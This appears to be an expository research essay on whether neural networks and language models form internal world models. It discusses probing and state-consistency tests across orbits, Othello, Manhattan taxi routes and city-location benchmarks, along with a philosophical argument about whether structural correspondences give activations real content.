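Suppose an agent starts on the first of five squares in a row. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end on the second square. The researchers label each square 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune the network on 100 labeled sequences, and record its labels for other sequences. They do this 100 times with new random labels. If $m_D(x)$ is the network's label for sequence $x$ after training on dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ is the square where $x$ ends, the two scores are

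$$\begin{aligned}
\text{respecting state} &= \Pr\bigl[m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\bigr],\\
\text{distinguishing state} &= 1 - \Pr\bigl[m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\bigr].
\end{aligned}$$

A network that labels everything 1 gets a perfect first score and the worst possible second score. The researchers rescale both scores so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. For orbits, the labels are random linear functions of the planet's state, and the researchers compare the transformer with a method that knows that state. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

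Unlike a linear probe, this test doesn't depend on how a network encodes the state. In Othello, the network can represent discs as black and white or as "mine" and "theirs", because the test depends only on whether two games have reached the same board. A transformer that made legal moves 99.9% of the time scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. It was more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same next moves, which are all it needs to predict a game.

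The Othello results also raise a doubt about the probe. A transformer with random starting weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on Othello hadn't improved either score. But when both networks were then trained to predict which player had more discs, the Othello-trained one was right 95.6% of the time and the one that started from random weights 75.4%. Training on Othello had therefore given the network useful information about the board that the two scores didn't capture. Across the five kinds of trained network, those with better scores tended to learn new board tasks better, but five is a small sample.

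### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's force

In a February 2026 reply, Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to training choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn from data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. It learned this only roughly, as a linear probe on the token vectors recovered position with an $R^2$ of 0.86, which is probably too imprecise for calculating forces.

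In a simpler experiment with waves, the error of the learned map followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ is the number of bins. Ten times as many bins therefore require about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. Giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids the problem but creates another, because small errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Adding some noise to the earlier positions during training fixed this.

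Even then, the network didn't learn Newton's law until Liu and colleagues changed how many earlier positions it could see. With 100 positions, linear probes read the size and shape of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. With only two positions, they read the force better than the ellipse, with an $R^2$ of 0.999 for the force. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions, so choosing between the two by accuracy would have favored the one that represented force less well.

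This evidence comes from linear probes alone, and a simple calculation suggests caution. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the force per unit of mass is approximately

$$\frac{\vec r_{t+1} - 2\vec r_t + \vec r_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}.$$

If a network retains its two input positions and accurately predicts the next one, a probe can therefore roughly recover the force from those three positions, even if the network never used force to make the prediction. The approximation is poor when a planet passes close to the sun, so it probably doesn't explain the whole 0.999. A probe trained on the three true positions would provide the missing baseline.

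Limiting the network to two positions also works only because every sun in this dataset has the same mass. In the original data the masses varied, and a network can't infer how strongly a sun pulls from two positions. It is unclear whether the Newtonian network would pass the force test that the original network failed.

### What physics leaves open

A known law doesn't tell researchers which quantities to look for inside a network. The origin, axes and units of an orbit are all matters of choice. The same law also allows different calculations. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained small transformers to predict a mass on a spring. Its next position $x$ and velocity $v$ follow exactly from a single matrix:

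$$\begin{pmatrix} x_{n+1}\\ v_{n+1}\end{pmatrix} = e^{A\Delta t}\begin{pmatrix} x_n\\ v_n\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1\\ -\omega_0^2 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

where $\omega_0$ sets how fast the spring oscillates. A network could also approximate this matrix with a few terms of a series, or combine several earlier steps. Probes found traces of all three methods. The researchers concluded from further tests, including interventions, that the transformers use the exact matrix.

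Physicists can also write the same mechanics in Hamilton's form, which uses position and momentum, or in Lagrange's, which uses position and velocity. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, trained networks to build an equation of motion from 172 possible terms. One network trained on a simple spring used about 42 of them, although Newton's equation needs only one. As the researchers added more systems, the learned theories moved from something like Hamilton's form toward Lagrange's. The inputs were positions and velocities, which may have favored that result. Similarly, the networks in *Hamilton-Jacobi Networks* (2026) learn quantities that stay constant along a path, but training determines them only up to a choice of frame.

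Physics has no single right answer for a probe either. Its advantage is that researchers can translate exactly between the alternatives and check that they all predict the same motion.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Street navigation is an intermediate case, with a real map and exact rules but no natural language. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. Each route was a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The state is the current intersection and the destination, and the street map determines which moves are legal.

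Checking whether the next move is legal is a weak test. Imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns of 1,000 spaces, in which players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, a network should allow the same continuations after both. If two routes lead to different states, it should identify the continuations that are legal after only one of them.

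| Training routes | Next move legal | Intersection read by a linear probe | Same state recognized | Different states distinguished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes, varied for traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random routes | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 1% of its moves with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The network trained on random routes still completed 74% of its routes when they replaced three-quarters of its moves. Yet a map reconstructed from its routes contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. A map reconstructed from correct routes, with random errors added at the network's error rate, was much closer to the real one.

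The score for recognizing the same state is strict. A move counts as allowed if the network gives it a probability above 1%, so the network fails if it gives a move 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after another route to the same state. The training method in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) later raised the score to 0.71. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that treating equivalent routes more alike can make a network slightly worse at telling different states apart, though an addition to the training reduced this problem.

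For probes of Lisbon or Madrid, the important comparison is between the second and third columns of scores. A linear probe read the intersection almost perfectly from a network that treated half of the equivalent routes inconsistently. Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in ordinary-language puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 for recognizing that two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible. The best of the eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored 0.53.

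### Five questions for each domain

The table compares orbits and taxi routes with the domains that researchers use to test language models.

| Domain | Is the full state known? | Is there a rule distinct from the recorded values? | Are the units free of convention? | Can researchers generate new cases and counterfactuals? | Is the truth independent of the training text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
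| Orbits | Yes | Yes, the law of gravity | No, but exact conversions exist | Yes, without limit | Yes |
| Taxi routes | Yes | Partly: the map gives legal moves but is itself a record | Yes for intersections | Yes, including detours | Yes |
| Places | No, only location | Only geometry | Distances up to scale; longitude no | Only by inventing places | Yes |
| Historical dates | No, only the date | Only order and intervals | Intervals up to scale; year numbers no | Only by inventing events | Yes, though most evidence is written |
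| Days and months | Yes | Yes, counting in a cycle | No | New sums, but no new days | Yes, but not of human custom |
| Colors | No | A formula fitted to judgments | No | Many new shades, few new names | Partly |
| Described layouts | Only what the text determines | Yes, the logic of spatial relations | Order yes, distances no | Yes, without limit | Yes |
| Objects in boxes | Yes | Yes | Yes, no units needed | Yes, without limit | Yes |

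Places have a geometry, but no law determines where they are. Adding 10° to every longitude would change the coordinates but not the distances between places, so distances are a better reference. Dates have order and intervals, but no law determines them either. If Karl Popper had been born 30 years later, he would have been 30 years younger on any given day of his life, but no rule determines when he would have died.

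The days of the week follow an exact rule, but people invented it. For colors, people supply both the text and the reference, and even CIELAB matches their judgments imperfectly. A described room avoids both problems, but the description may leave much of the room's state unspecified.

The box tasks are the closest to physics and don't need units, but the researchers chose the rules. Models also don't seem to apply those rules one sentence at a time.

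The benchmarks differ from physics most on new cases. When researchers test a probe on held-out cities, the cities are new to the probe, but the language model has probably read about them. A new orbit is new to the network as well, and a few positions determine the rest of it. Nothing comparable determines the latitude of a town founded tomorrow, so to test a model on such a town, researchers have to state its location or give clues to it, in the prompt or in further training.

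### Can a match with the world give activations content?

Suppose that researchers find a map in a model's activations and show that the model uses it. Do those activations represent places, or only the words people use about them? The philosopher Iwan Williams discusses this in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* His argument has four steps:

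1. Activations can match part of the world in structure, for example when the activations for neighboring cities are close together.
2. Such a match gives the activations content about the world if the model exploits it. Later processing must respond to the relations between the activations, and the model's success must depend on how well those relations match the world.
3. A model that handles only text can meet both conditions, because an accurate internal map may help it to produce the right words.
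4. A text-only model's activations can therefore have content about the world, and experiments have to show whether they do.

For the sake of argument, Williams assumes the second step, which is a popular view in the philosophy of mind. That view requires exploitation because structural matches are easy to find. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but this wouldn't help the frog catch flies.

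There is some evidence that models respond to relations between activations. Williams cites an experiment in which adding one fixed vector changed the answer "Poland" to "Warsaw" and "China" to "Beijing". However, the vector had no effect in 37% of cases, and the experiment concerned capitals rather than distances on a map.

One objection goes back to Bender and Koller, who imagined an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable and learns to imitate the messages. The octopus can reply sensibly about coconuts without ever having encountered one. The objection is strong if content requires contact with the thing itself. It is weaker against an account based on structure, but it applies again when we ask what counts as success for a system that only exchanges text.

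Williams's answer depends on how the model was trained. Imagine that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and few people notice. For a model trained only to predict text, "Warsaw" is still a successful answer because people keep writing it. Williams argues that training on human ratings is different because it can reward answers for being true. But raters can reward only what they believe to be true, and in this example they would also prefer "Warsaw". The account also has the odd consequence that two models with identical weights could have different tasks, and perhaps different content, because of their histories.

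The most serious difficulty in interpreting experiments is that a model might succeed because its activations match word statistics, with the match to geography only a side effect. Williams proposes adjusting the two matches separately, which is possible where they differ. For example, Australia may appear more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra. If moving the activations closer to the true capitals improves the model's answers more than moving them closer to the word statistics, the model is using the match with the world. The intervention that moved Tokyo toward Buenos Aires adjusted only the geographic match, so it couldn't show which match explains the model's success.

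### Enough for representation, or only stored facts?

Williams's test needs true capitals and word counts but no scientific law, which supports the claim that partial benchmarks are enough for testing representation. To find out whether activations represent latitude, researchers need the true latitudes, a baseline for what words already reveal, and an intervention. They don't need an equivalent of Newton's law, which these benchmarks lack.

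The claim is right about single properties but not about whole world models, because knowing a state is different from knowing how it changes. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a world model faithful if its internal state $z_t$ preserves the true state and satisfies

$$\hat f(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1},$$

where $a_t$ is an action and $\hat f$ is the model's own prediction of what follows. In other words, predicting the next internal state must give the same result as observing the real outcome and encoding it. In a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart, they gave a planner the exact state but added noise to its predictions. Probes still had an $R^2$ of 1, while the planner's performance fell. Researchers could run a similar check on the boxes, which have actions and a next state, but a map of cities has neither.

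Benchmarks without a law can test more than stored facts. Facts stored separately have different consequences from facts stored in a common arrangement, and researchers can test those consequences without a law. Much of the evidence on places and dates still fits the opposite claim, that such benchmarks test only stored facts. A model has to learn Lisbon's latitude from text, and knowing only each place's country would give a higher $R^2$ than any Llama-2 probe achieved.

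*Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports such a test. The researchers gave five cities, including Paris and Lagos, meaningless code names. They fine-tuned a language model on the distances and directions from these cities to known ones at least 2,000 kilometers away. When asked which city a code name stood for, the model was right 56% of the time on average. No training example stated the answer, so the model must have combined the clues with geography it already knew. However, the cities were few and very well known, and the model could have identified them by recalling and comparing facts, without an internal map.

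In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) had more control over what the model knew. He trained small transformers on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, identified only by number. The networks never saw the cities' coordinates, but linear probes could recover them after most kinds of training. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. Their distances and angles to the real cities follow from geometry, so they provide the new cases that geography normally lacks.

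Whether the network added the new cities to its map depended on the kind of question used to train it on them. Training on angles let it use the cities in other kinds of question too, while training on distances let it answer little beyond questions about their distances. When the training combined distances with another kind of question, a probe's errors in locating the new cities were nearly ten times as large as after combinations without distances. A network trained on the same cities from the beginning placed them as accurately as any others, so their position in the ocean didn't cause the errors. In all these cases, the coordinates of the original cities remained easy to read, so a probe tested only on those cities would have missed the failure.
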